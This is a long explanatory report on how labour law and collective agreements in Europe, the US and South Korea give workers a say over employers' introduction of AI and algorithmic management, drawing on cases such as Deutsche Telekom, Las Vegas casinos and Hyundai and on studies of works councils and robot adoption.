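French employees have a weaker right than German ones but sometimes a stronger way to enforce it. Firms with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before they introduce new technology. The council has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. The employer pays 80% of the expert's fee. If the council misses the deadline, the law treats its opinion as negative. The employer can then go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

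In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a firm to stop using several AI tools until the consultation was over and set a daily penalty for breaches. The firm argued that it was only running a pilot, but the court found that employees were already working with the tools, so the firm had in effect introduced them before the consultation ended.

Judging by Covington's list, a German firm that ran a pilot without the consultation required by section 90 would face no such order, unless the tool also involved a matter that needs the council's consent. The protection a right gives workers thus depends on what a court does when the employer ignores it, as well as on whether the law requires consultation or co-determination. But the French order lasted only until the council had given its opinion, after which the employer was free to switch the tools back on.

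Most private-sector employees in the United States have neither right. About 6% of them belonged to a union in 2024, and American law does not provide for works councils. Employers can't easily create a substitute, because the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids them from dominating or supporting a labour organisation. Congress wanted to prevent sham unions, but the rule also makes it legally risky for a firm to set up a staff committee that negotiates about AI.

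Where there is a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in *First National Maintenance* that a firm did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on employees. Employers can make a similar argument about labour-saving technology, and the outcome depends on the facts of the case. A union at the tax firm might therefore end up negotiating severance pay and transfers for the 14 preparers after management has chosen the software.

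The log of each worker's output is probably a stronger bargaining subject for the union. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, held that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras at work, and the log raises a similar issue. But if talks reach a deadlock, the employer can generally impose its last offer, and no conciliation committee rules on the dispute. The Economic Policy Institute's brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more countervailing power as employers deploy AI. Until Congress changes the law, unions have to negotiate for that power in each contract.

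### What EU law adds

A 2002 EU directive sets a minimum standard for all member states, requiring employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Each country can choose whether to apply it to firms with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. The directive doesn't provide for co-determination or mention AI.

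The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the tax firm's log because the log contains personal data. The regulation also restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), by the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a decision can count as automated even if a person takes part, when that person has no real influence on the outcome. The case concerned a credit score, but the same reasoning could apply to a manager who dismisses whoever ranks last in the log without looking any further. Also in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of driver deactivations was merely symbolic.

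The GDPR mainly protects individuals, and only against misuse of their data. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. For example, a tax firm could tell its staff exactly what it logs and then raise their target from five returns an hour to nine.

Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the workers concerned before using a high-risk AI system at work. The act's high-risk uses include recruitment, monitoring and evaluating employees' performance, and decisions on dismissal. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

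According to Pape's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *Towards a quality jobs act*, the EU's AI Act puts fewer obligations on firms that use high-risk AI than on those that supply it. Employers must inform workers and ensure human oversight, but the act gives workers no right to be consulted. AI that has no significant effect on a human decision, for example because it only does preparatory work, is exempt from the high-risk category. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tool that uses AI to rate individual workers would remain high-risk.

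The Platform Work Directive goes further, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms must explain their automated decisions, have a person review them on request, and consult workers' representatives about new systems. Only a human may decide to end someone's contract or close their account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

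### Which workplaces fall in the gaps

EU law now covers most of the ways an algorithm can affect a courier's working conditions, but a tax preparer's protection depends on the size of the firm, whether it has a works council, and how the software works.

A tax office with 12 employees is below both thresholds in the 2002 directive. In Germany, its staff could elect a works council, since the minimum is five employees, but few workplaces of its size have one. Employees without a council still have the right under section 81 to be told how planned technology will affect their own job. If their skills will no longer be sufficient, the employer must discuss with them how they could adapt those skills. Employees have these discussions alone, and the employer makes the decisions.

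Simple software can also fall outside the AI Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the act as primarily a product safety regulation that doesn't cover algorithmic management systems outside its definition of AI. If the assistant uses AI only to read papers, and an ordinary counter adds up the finished returns, the act may not cover the monitoring, even though a target based on the counter is just as hard for the preparer to meet.

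Such tools are already common. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% said they currently used it to monitor performance. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (17 December 2025) cites a survey in which fewer than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation. More than half of employers and managers said they had informed their staff, so some of them may be counting notices that their staff don't remember.

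### From the Parliament's resolution to the Quality Jobs Act

In the resolution, the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules covering every worker and employer in the Union. Employers would have to describe in writing which algorithmic management systems they use or plan to use, what data these collect and how they affect working conditions. A new system or update that affects pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time would count as a substantial change under the 2002 directive, so the employer would have to consult workers' representatives about it, whether or not the software met the definition of AI. The Parliament also wants to ban the processing of data about workers' emotional states, private messages and time off duty.

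This would close the gap for the simple counter. It would help the 12-person office less, because the consultation duty would probably still depend on the old directive's size thresholds. The resolution isn't binding. The Commission can decide what to propose, and the Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text.

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers in two rounds, the second of which ended on 28 September 2026. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the plans cover algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. In August the Commission had not said whether the act would be one directive or several.

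As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not adopted the proposal, which was due on 15 December, and the text could still change. Public information about it comes from leaked drafts. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that one draft would ban dismissals by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems, and create an EU-wide right to disconnect from work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, describes a ban on using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities from brain data, with possible exceptions, such as for detecting fatigue in dangerous jobs. Member states would also have to keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers on how to do so.

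The reported bans would do little for the tax preparers, because their employer does not want their brain data and a manager signs the dismissals. Whether the act helps them depends on its provisions on information and consultation, which the press reports hardly mention.

The Quality Jobs Act will also take years to have any effect. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law. At the same speed, the Quality Jobs Act would bind employers from about the end of 2031.

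### Employers' case against new rules and the unions' case for them

BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiations between unions and employers. According to Pape's briefing, it considers job quality in Europe generally good and would prefer the EU to help firms create productive jobs. Employers can also point to the amount of existing law. A German firm that uses AI to log output may soon need its works council's consent, a legal basis under the GDPR and a notice under the AI Act. A new directive might require another document about the same log. The Parliament partly accepts this argument. In its resolution, it asks the Commission to avoid overlapping rules and test the effects on small firms, and notes that 64% of smaller firms see regulation or paperwork as their biggest problem.

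The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a directive specifically on AI and algorithms at work. Its *Quality Jobs Act* (2025), a list of demands, calls for employers to disclose the AI they use, for mandatory union involvement in decisions to deploy it, and for a right to challenge and overturn AI decisions. In its reply to the Commission's first consultation, ETUC (2026) argued that firms too often restructure without planning, training or meaningful negotiation, and that only binding rules would be enough.

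Not every union puts AI first, however. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and food rallied in Brussels. They demanded limits on subcontracting, rules for labour agencies and more inspections, according to a press release from the building workers' federation, EFBWW. These issues will compete with AI for space in the act.

The employers' complaint about duplication is strongest for large firms with works councils, because these firms already have to do most of what the Parliament wants. It is weak for a small office that uses a simple counter, which has almost no existing duties to duplicate. A rule that applied in full only where no equivalent right existed would address much of the complaint, but firms would argue about what counts as equivalent.

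The unions' case is strongest on timing. Aloisi and De Stefano, who want collective bargaining to cover the introduction and design of AI systems, argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence. The Parliament's recommendations require employers to inform workers before changes that substantially affect their working conditions, but set no deadline linked to the purchase. The tax firm could therefore tell its preparers after signing the contract and still meet the information rule.

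## What unions and firms have agreed about AI

Unions and works councils can negotiate contracts that set a deadline for notice where the law does not. The Culinary Union's contracts with the largest casino companies in Las Vegas require the companies to give it six months' notice before they introduce technology that could affect jobs. Such contracts can go well beyond the law, but they bind only the employers that sign them.

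### The parts of an AI clause

An AI clause can have up to nine parts, but few agreements contain all of them. Most leave the employer some way to comply without changing its plans.

| Part | What triggers it | How an employer can comply and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A new tool or an update | Call the tool ordinary software |
| Advance notice | A plan to introduce a tool | Choose the vendor first, then use the notice period to install the tool |
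| Trial with review | First use by some employees | Judge the trial only on speed and errors |
| Limits on monitoring | Records of what individuals do | Have a manager sign whatever the software recommends |
| Retraining before dismissal | The loss of a job | Offer a course for a worse-paid job |
| Job or income guarantee | A cut below an agreed number, or a fall in pay | Agree on a number below the one already planned |
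| Severance | A dismissal because of technology | Pay it, or blame weak sales for the dismissal |
| Share of the gains | Savings, or income from employees' work | Dispute how much of the gain came from AI |
| Dispute settlement | A complaint that the employer broke a rule | Keep using the tool until the ruling |

The definition of AI matters most, because an agreement's other provisions don't apply to software that the definition excludes. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes disputes in which employers tried to limit the term to systems that learn by themselves, which would have reduced the works council's say. *Artificial intelligence at the workplace* (industriAll Europe, 2024), a union guide for employee representatives, uses the AI Act's definition, under which a system must infer from its input how to produce its output.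 The simple counter that adds up each tax preparer's finished returns would fall outside both definitions. The Las Vegas contracts avoid this problem by covering AI, robotics and other new technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023).

With a trial clause, the tax firm might give its AI assistant to ten preparers for three months before the firm and the union decide whether the other 90 should get it. The outcome depends on what they agreed to measure. If the review covers only speed and errors, an assistant that works well will pass, even if it makes 14 people redundant. The vendor may also change the assistant after the trial.

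A ban on dismissals can cost an employer little. If 5% of the 100 preparers leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it has 95 after one year, 90 after two and 86 after three, the number it wanted. A three-year ban would delay some of the savings and spare current staff from dismissal, but it wouldn't keep any of the 14 posts. A guaranteed number of posts gives stronger protection, because the firm has to hire when people leave.

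### Deutsche Telekom sorts AI systems by risk

Deutsche Telekom, Europe's largest telecommunications company, has more than 90,000 employees in Germany. In October 2022 its management signed an "AI Manifesto" with its group works council, which represents employees across the whole group. Haipeter and colleagues studied the manifesto using company documents and interviews with council members.

Under the Manifesto, only people may take decisions that significantly affect an employee. The company may not use AI to monitor performance or analyse emotions, and it must tell employees when they are dealing with a learning machine. Management informs the council of a planned system as early as possible, and the council helps to draw up a profile of the system, which covers its data sources and risks. The council then uses five levels to decide what to do:

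- Level 1 systems barely touch employees' personal rights and need no new rules.
- Level 2 systems reduce employees' freedom to decide for themselves. Management has to assess the risks and explain the system, and the two sides usually renegotiate parts of the existing IT agreement.
- Levels 3 and 4 cover tools that could use sensors to record behaviour. They need approval in advance, and the company may have to give them up.
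- Level 5 covers tools that could monitor performance or behaviour with consequences for pay. The council rejects them unless an evaluation rules out this use.

This procedure also benefits management because it is faster. The council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each tool, but now one set of rules covers them all, and the two sides negotiate only about systems that depart from it. This addresses part of the German employers' complaint about updates. Some employers have reached a similar conclusion. The CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for personnel directors, recommends one master agreement with an addendum for each system and a standing joint committee.

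The five levels measure harm to personal rights, so a system's level indicates little about its effect on jobs. The tax firm's assistant would probably reach level 5 with its log on and level 1 with it off, although it replaces the same 14 people either way. Telekom's management does have to present its digitalisation goals in advance, which gives the council a chance to respond to planned cuts. But lost work is hard to trace because software automatically assigns employees new tasks to fill the time AI saves, and sometimes nobody is sure which tasks AI has taken over.

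Council members say they have rarely had to use their veto. This may mean that management drops objectionable plans early, or that the council objects to little. The study relies on the council's account, and three of its four authors work at an office that links Ruhr University Bochum with the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The study also describes the new rules as still in a learning phase a year after the signing.

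Other German firms under the same law have made less progress. IBM's German works council had an AI agreement by 2020, after council members, personnel staff and IT specialists learned the technical basics together in workshops. The agreement also sorts AI tools by the damage they could do, but the council and management had not fully settled what counts as AI. At Siemens, the council had no general agreement on AI by 2023. It had "AI cards", which explain what each tool does and how it may affect jobs, but it responded only after the tools were in use. The council may have had less reason to hurry because Siemens was mostly using simple assistants at the time.

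### Las Vegas casinos pay for the jobs they cut

The Culinary Union first won six months' notice of new technology in 2018, along with retraining and the chance for affected employees to apply for other jobs. *Mechanical bartenders are mixing drinks at MGM Springfield*, an article on the union's website, describes the casino company MGM bringing automated bartending to Las Vegas the next year. The contract allowed this as long as MGM gave notice and offered the retraining.

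In 2023 the Culinary union therefore bargained for more influence over which technology MGM buys and more money for workers who lose their jobs to it. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023) reports the terms as Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, described them. The union takes part in choosing prototypes and vendors, and MGM must offer training to anyone affected by new technology. Employees who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year of service, plus six months of health and pension benefits.

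A bartender with ten years' service would receive $20,000. Wages and benefits will be worth about $37 an hour by the end of the five-year contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold on Vegas Casinos*, so the payment equals about three months of full-time pay and benefits. A casino would recover that quickly from a machine that did the bartender's whole job, but the payment could still deter it from buying so-so technology, which saves little on each drink.

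The contract's protections also apply if an AI tool has no effect on jobs at first but later starts to eliminate them. Pappageorge explains in Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers* that the protections take effect from that point. For example, a hotel might install a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, and an update two years later might let it check in guests. The front-desk staff would then be entitled to retraining or severance.

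Pappageorge says the union invokes these protections "multiple times every month", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. That doesn't show whether the protections have saved any jobs. Almost everything known about the terms comes from the union, and The Nevada Independent noted in its report on the deals that the contract language was not public.

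### Hollywood writers and Korean car workers

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, was on strike throughout the summer of 2023. The studios then agreed that AI can't count as a writer, that they can't force writers to use it, and that they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. A studio also can't reduce a writer's credit by providing an AI draft and calling the job a rewrite. These rules protect the pay and credit of writers whom a studio hires, but the studio can still commission fewer scripts.

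The 2026 contract keeps these rules and runs until 1 May 2030. It also adds a rule on using scripts to train AI, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial system that generates content must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then request a discussion, including about payment to writers. Nothing in the summary requires the company to pay, so writers are not guaranteed a share of the gains. A studio that trains its own tool on scripts it already owns might not have to give notice.

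Disputes over the contract go to arbitrators, and the new deal adds arbitrators to hear cases in Los Angeles and New York. This may matter because a right to notice is of little use if the Guild has to wait years for a ruling when notice isn't given.

The union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea wanted job protection against Atlas, a humanoid robot that the company plans to use in its factories abroad. In June 2026 the union was ready to use a strike as leverage, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). The strikes that followed totaled 60 hours and included the first full-day strike in ten years. Their cost is uncertain. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts it at around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales, while *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new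 vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts it at more than 1 trillion won, or about $720 million.

Under the deal of 25 August, Hyundai will share its progress on new technologies with the union and work with employees on changes in manufacturing, but the union can't block the use of robots. Hyundai will also hire 500 production workers.

The hiring commitment is much weaker than a job guarantee. 권 and 황 (2026) report in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* that Hyundai will hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, while more than 2,000 retire every year. On its own, the commitment would let the production workforce shrink by more than 3,500 over those two years without any dismissals. Its main merit is that it creates openings for people who don't yet work at Hyundai, whereas most of the clauses in Las Vegas and at Telekom protect only existing employees. This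 matters because reduced hiring is probably the main way AI has hurt young workers so far.

Hyundai's union members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). The two sides had disputed pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as well as robots, so it is hard to say how much the strikes affected the technology terms.

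### Where the leverage came from

*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the International Labour Organization, concludes that negotiations over AI are more effective when employers can't easily escape them by outsourcing or moving the work, when the law or other institutions support workers' collective voice, and when unions include weaker groups of workers as well as their core members.

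Las Vegas meets the first condition because a casino can't move its bars and bedrooms to another state. The union's strike threat was also credible. It set its deadline about a week before the city's new Formula 1 race in November 2023, and its members' strike at the New Frontier casino, which began in 1991, lasted more than six years, according to Fortune (2023). The union also represents workers at most of the casinos on the Strip, so a company that gives notice and pays severance has few local rivals that can avoid both. This reduces the competitive disadvantage that makes voluntary consultation fragile.

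Telekom's works council relies on its legal rights, above all its veto over monitoring. But the council at Siemens has the same rights, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Nearly 80% of Telekom's employees belong to a union, a legacy of its past as a public company, and the council has a committee of IT experts that a small firm could not staff. Haipeter and colleagues add that employee representatives have much more influence when a company develops its own AI than when it buys a finished product. The tax preparers would have less influence because their firm buys its assistant from a vendor.

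Employee representatives can limit monitoring through cooperation with management as well as through strong legal rights. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compares contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Employee representatives protected workers' privacy in both, but those in Norway relied more on cooperation with management.

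Hyundai's union could stop production in South Korea, but its contract doesn't cover the foreign factories where Atlas robots will start work. If the robots make those factories cheaper to run, the company can build more cars there. Costly strikes therefore gave the union less power over technology than over pay.

Unions also have to weigh AI protections against their other demands. KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reports that the screenwriters reached their 2026 deal in less than a month, while their industry was shrinking. Their main concern was their health fund, and they won contributions projected to add at least $321 million to it. On AI, they kept the earlier rules and gained the right to notice and to request a discussion.

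These explanations rest on a small number of cases, and researchers mostly choose firms where some negotiation took place. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions*, a 2026 article in the journal *Work and Occupations*, offers a more controlled comparison of works councils' attempts to influence AI tools at three German information and communications technology companies. All three operate under the same national law, so differences between them should point to other sources of power.

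### Why such clauses are rare

Most unions in Europe are far from having a Telekom-style agreement. TransFormWork 2's *Final Comparative Report* (2026) covers education, financial services, health, industry and the news media in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Poland and Romania. Some of these countries have begun to adapt their labour law or negotiate collective agreements on matters such as automated monitoring, while others lag behind. The report's abstract cites collective agreements in Italy and tripartite talks in Poland as promising practices, though such talks don't bind any particular employer.

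The report points to three obstacles. Employers reveal little about their AI systems, they seldom involve workers in decisions to use them, and both sides lack skills. These problems reinforce each other, because a union that doesn't know about a tool can't ask to bargain over it, and one that does know may not understand what the tool records. AI adoption is higher in Ireland and Malta than in the eastern and southern countries, where many unions may not have faced the issue yet.

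A Bulgarian union confederation led the project, which also aimed to support an EU directive on algorithmic management, so the confederation had an interest in finding gaps. But employers' organisations from Cyprus, Malta and Romania helped write the report, which makes it harder to dismiss as a union complaint.

In 2020, European union and employer organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation, which includes principles on human control of AI and on surveillance. These principles bind an individual employer only when someone negotiates them into a contract locally. The GDPR also allows collective agreements to set more specific rules for employees' data.

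Even in Germany, negotiating takes a lot of outside help. IG Metall's "Work 2020" project gave works councils support from consultants and union officials, and up to ten workshops each. Nearly 100 companies joined, and about 20 of them reached agreements on digitalisation, mostly on the council's right to take part in future projects, according to Haipeter and colleagues. Smaller councils in particular tend to lack the time and technical knowledge to do more than react.

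### Workers without an agreement

Workers without a union agreement depend on the law and their employer's goodwill. TechEquity's *Take the mic* (2025) calls unions the most effective institutions through which workers can influence technology, but it also considers other channels because only a minority of American workers belong to a union. The owner of a non-union casino might offer bartenders the same notice and severance as a union contract, for example to keep them from leaving or organising. The owner could withdraw those terms at any time.

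Even at a firm with an agreement, contractors, temporary staff and applicants usually have no claim to the retraining or severance that permanent employees have won. If the tax firm sent its data entry to an outside company that used AI, the tax firm's preparers might still have a claim, but the outside company's staff would not.

Algorithmic management can make it harder for workers to negotiate. *No works council election for app/AI organisations*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes decisions by regional labour courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg. The businesses involved used an app to plan shifts and assign jobs, and had no human manager on site. The courts held that such a site is not an independent establishment, so its workers can't validly elect their own works council. These workers may therefore have no local council to negotiate about the software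 that instructs them.

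## What worker participation changes

Agreements like Deutsche Telekom's record what employees' representatives have won, but not how much difference it makes. A casino can promise severance to bartenders it never planned to replace, and a works council may take credit for stopping a tool that management had already abandoned. To measure the difference, researchers compare workplaces where employees have a say with similar workplaces where they don't. They have looked at whether firms adopt a technology, which version they choose, what happens to the workers, and whether productivity rises.

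All these comparisons are hard to interpret because workplaces with a works council or a union tend to be larger, be more productive and pay better than others. A council can therefore look effective simply because it is in a successful firm. Generative AI is also too recent for researchers to have followed many firms through its introduction, so most of the evidence on what happens after adoption concerns robots and older software.

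### Whether firms adopt the technology

In theory, employee representation could slow adoption or speed it up. An employer may invest less if it expects its staff to bargain for a share of the gains, or if consultation takes months. But a union that pushes up wages makes machines more attractive, and employees who trust management may share what they know and agree to retrain.

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) analysed a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter of the workplaces had formal employee representation, such as a union or works council. After adjusting only for industry and country, these workplaces were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use digital tools that analyse data. Adjusting for size, age, type of workforce and competition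 as well reduced the gaps to 1.4 and 3.8 points, so these characteristics accounted for about three-quarters or more of the original gaps. Other differences between firms may explain some of the remainder, since the survey could not capture everything that makes a firm well run.

In Italy, employees can demand a representative body only in firms with more than 15 employees, which allows a better test. A firm with 16 employees is unlikely to be much better run than one with 15, so comparing firms just above and just below the line comes close to an experiment. Belloc and colleagues found that representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points and had no clear effect on robots. Firms above the line also did more training and changed their processes more often, but they hired and lost people at the same rate as firms below it. The size of the effect depends on the statistical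 method, and the result applies to small Italian firms near the threshold. A 2019 German study by Genz and colleagues, which Belloc and colleagues cite, found instead that works councils reduced the use of digital technologies, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work.

There is little evidence that worker representation stops firms from adopting technology, as some employers fear, and only slightly more that it leads them to adopt it, as some unions claim.

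For generative AI, the widest evidence comes from a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, reports that 12% used tools such as ChatGPT at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to generative AI, 1.5% of workers used it, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

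Henseke also measured employees' say at work with four questions: whether their employer consulted them before setting objectives, and whether they helped improve work processes, could influence decisions important to their work, and could apply their own ideas. Among employees in the same occupation, those with more say were more likely to turn exposure to AI into use. The coefficient is 0.025 for employee say alone and 0.016 after controlling for sex, education, training, task type and workplace size.

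Exposure and say are both measured in standard deviations, which show how far people typically are from the average. For a worker with average say, one standard deviation more exposure goes with an increase of roughly 5 percentage points in the chance of using AI. For a worker whose say is one standard deviation above average, the increase is closer to 6.5 points. The 6.5 figure is approximate because the 5 points come from a slightly different calculation that includes the self-employed. The difference between the two workers is noticeable but far smaller than the difference between occupations.

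The link between having a say and turning exposure into use may not be an effect of participation. Managers tend to consult people they trust, who may also be the ones who try new tools. The four questions are also about a person's own influence, so they don't measure whether the workplace has a union or a works council. Countries where employees have more say did not have a clearly stronger link between exposure and use (a correlation of 0.19, which could easily be chance), while countries with more workplace training did (0.49), once Henseke allowed for how many people work at computers. Men still turned exposure into use more often than women with the same say, education and type of work.

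Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and AI use at work has grown quickly since. In surveys Henseke cites, the share of US workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Having a say may matter more for early adopters than for people who start using a tool because everyone around them does.

### Which technology firms choose

The best evidence on the choice of technology comes from German factories. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) used a large national survey of workplaces to identify plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Plants with a works council were about as likely to adopt robots as other plants and had about as many robots per worker. But among 187 of the new adopters, the share of robots that work behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher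 in plants with a council. These robots are usually larger and more productive than the cheap ones that work alongside people.

Findeisen and colleagues argue that works councils discourage "so-so automation", which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. If a council makes it more expensive to displace workers, a machine has to save more to be worth buying, so firms give up the least productive machines first.

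At the tax firm, for example, savings from the productive version of the AI assistant would cover the cost of a social plan in about four months. The so-so version saves only 2% of the department's costs and displaces about 19 people when demand is weak. Compensating them under the same severance formula would cost a little over 6% of annual costs, which the firm would need more than three years to earn back. By then the software would probably be out of date. A council that can't veto job cuts might therefore still prevent some of them by making the weakest tools unprofitable.

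The robot data fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Findeisen and colleagues compared plants of similar size and age in the same industry, with a similar share of highly skilled staff, and present the result as a correlation rather than a causal effect. A plant with plenty of money could both buy better robots and have a good relationship with its council. Whether a robot has a fence is also only a rough sign of its quality.

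*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) found that employee representation was associated with more monitoring of employees rather than less in the same 2019 European survey. About 27% of workplaces used data analytics to monitor employees' performance, and those with representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so than similar workplaces without them. They were also more likely to have expanded their use of these analytics over the previous three years.

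The likely reason is that workers who feel watched may trust management less and put in less effort. Representatives can reduce this problem by negotiating limits on how managers use the data, which makes monitoring more worthwhile for the employer. But they also make monitoring slower to introduce and less useful for disciplining people, so in theory representation could lead to either more monitoring or less.

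The monitoring study also used size thresholds in several countries, as the Italian test did, to separate the effect of representation from that of firm quality. Representation was again associated with more monitoring. But crossing a threshold raised the share of workplaces with representatives by only 4.6 percentage points, so the result depends on a small number of workplaces. The survey also recorded size, representation and monitoring at a single point in time. In some workplaces, employees may have elected representatives because the employer had started to monitor them.

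Even if the effect is real, the survey doesn't show how employers used the data. If the council at the tax firm accepted the assistant's log on condition that managers see only team totals, the firm would count as a user of digital monitoring, just like a firm that ranks its preparers every week. Participation may thus lead to more monitoring on gentler terms. Whether that is a good result depends on whether employees would otherwise have had harsher monitoring or none.

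*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD working paper, describes a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms that tested whether consultation can change a design. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which Milanez varied in ways that affected productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that, in their judgment, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

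The experiment supports the claim that some systems are worse for workers than they need to be, and that talking to workers can reveal this. But the participants judged the outcome themselves, and a manager who accepts a slower pace in a simulation doesn't have to meet real targets at that pace. The agreement also covered how the system would manage people, not how many the firm would keep, and the two sides usually disagree more about job numbers. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries.

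### What happens to the workers

The German robot study has the strongest evidence here, because it follows individual people through official employment records, even after they leave the plant. Findeisen and colleagues selected 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, all aged 25 to 60 and with at least two years at their plant before the robots arrived. They matched each worker in a plant that adopted robots with one in a plant that never did. The two worked in the same industry and broad type of job, for similar pay, and either both plants had a works council or neither did.

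They then estimated the effect of robots separately for plants with and without a council, and compared the two. Both members of each pair came from the same type of plant, so any general advantage of plants with councils cancels out, leaving the difference a council makes when robots arrive.

In plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after robots arrived than their counterparts in plants without robots. In plants without a council, robots did not make workers more likely to stay. About 12% of all the workers had left after three years, so 4 points is a large difference. Three years after the robots arrived, workers in plants without a council were about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere, while those in plants with a council were as likely to have one as before.

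Older workers accounted for most of this loss. Without a council, robots made production workers aged 55 or over about 3 percentage points less likely to still have a job. Councils raised older workers' employment by about 2 percentage points. Younger workers who left usually found other work, so a council had less effect on whether they had a job than on where they worked.

German works councils made no difference to the average worker's pay, but they helped workers in simple, repetitive manual jobs, which robots most often take over. Those who stayed at a plant with a council earned about 3.5% more than they would have without one, or roughly €105 a month for someone on €3,000. Their pay didn't rise, but the pay of similar workers fell in plants without a council. Councils can't bargain over general wages, but they have a say in each worker's pay grade, which can stop a firm from downgrading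 people when their jobs become easier. Older workers seem to have gained in the same way, although that estimate is less certain.

Plants with councils also trained more people. Before plants adopted robots, the share of workers trained in a given year was about 5 points higher in those with councils. The gap widened to about 15 points around the time of adoption and then fell back to about 7. Only the 15-point gap is statistically significant, and it was similar for low-skilled and high-skilled workers. Low-skilled workers probably benefited more in relative terms, because only 18% of them received any training before adoption. Freeman and Lazear, whom Findeisen and colleagues cite, argued in 1995 that people are more willing to learn skills specific to their firm if they expect to keep their job. The extra job security may therefore explain part of the extra training.

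But around the time of adoption, plants with councils hired significantly fewer new people than other plants that were installing robots, and total employment was no different. The councils shifted jobs towards people already employed at the plant without saving jobs overall. German law gives councils this role, since existing employees elect them, but the effect on hiring matters for AI because employers seem to have cut back mainly on hiring young people. A council that protects all 100 preparers at the tax firm could make it harder for a graduate to get a job there.

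Councils improved retention only when workers were easy to replace. Findeisen and colleagues measured how easy they were to replace by comparing job seekers with vacancies in each plant's occupations and region. The effect was strong in the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy. In the other plants, workers stayed about equally often with or without a council. The law protects employees whether or not they are easy to replace, but it changes the outcome only when the employer would rather let them go. If AI reduces demand for tax preparers everywhere at once, employers will find them easy to replace, and a council should make more difference.

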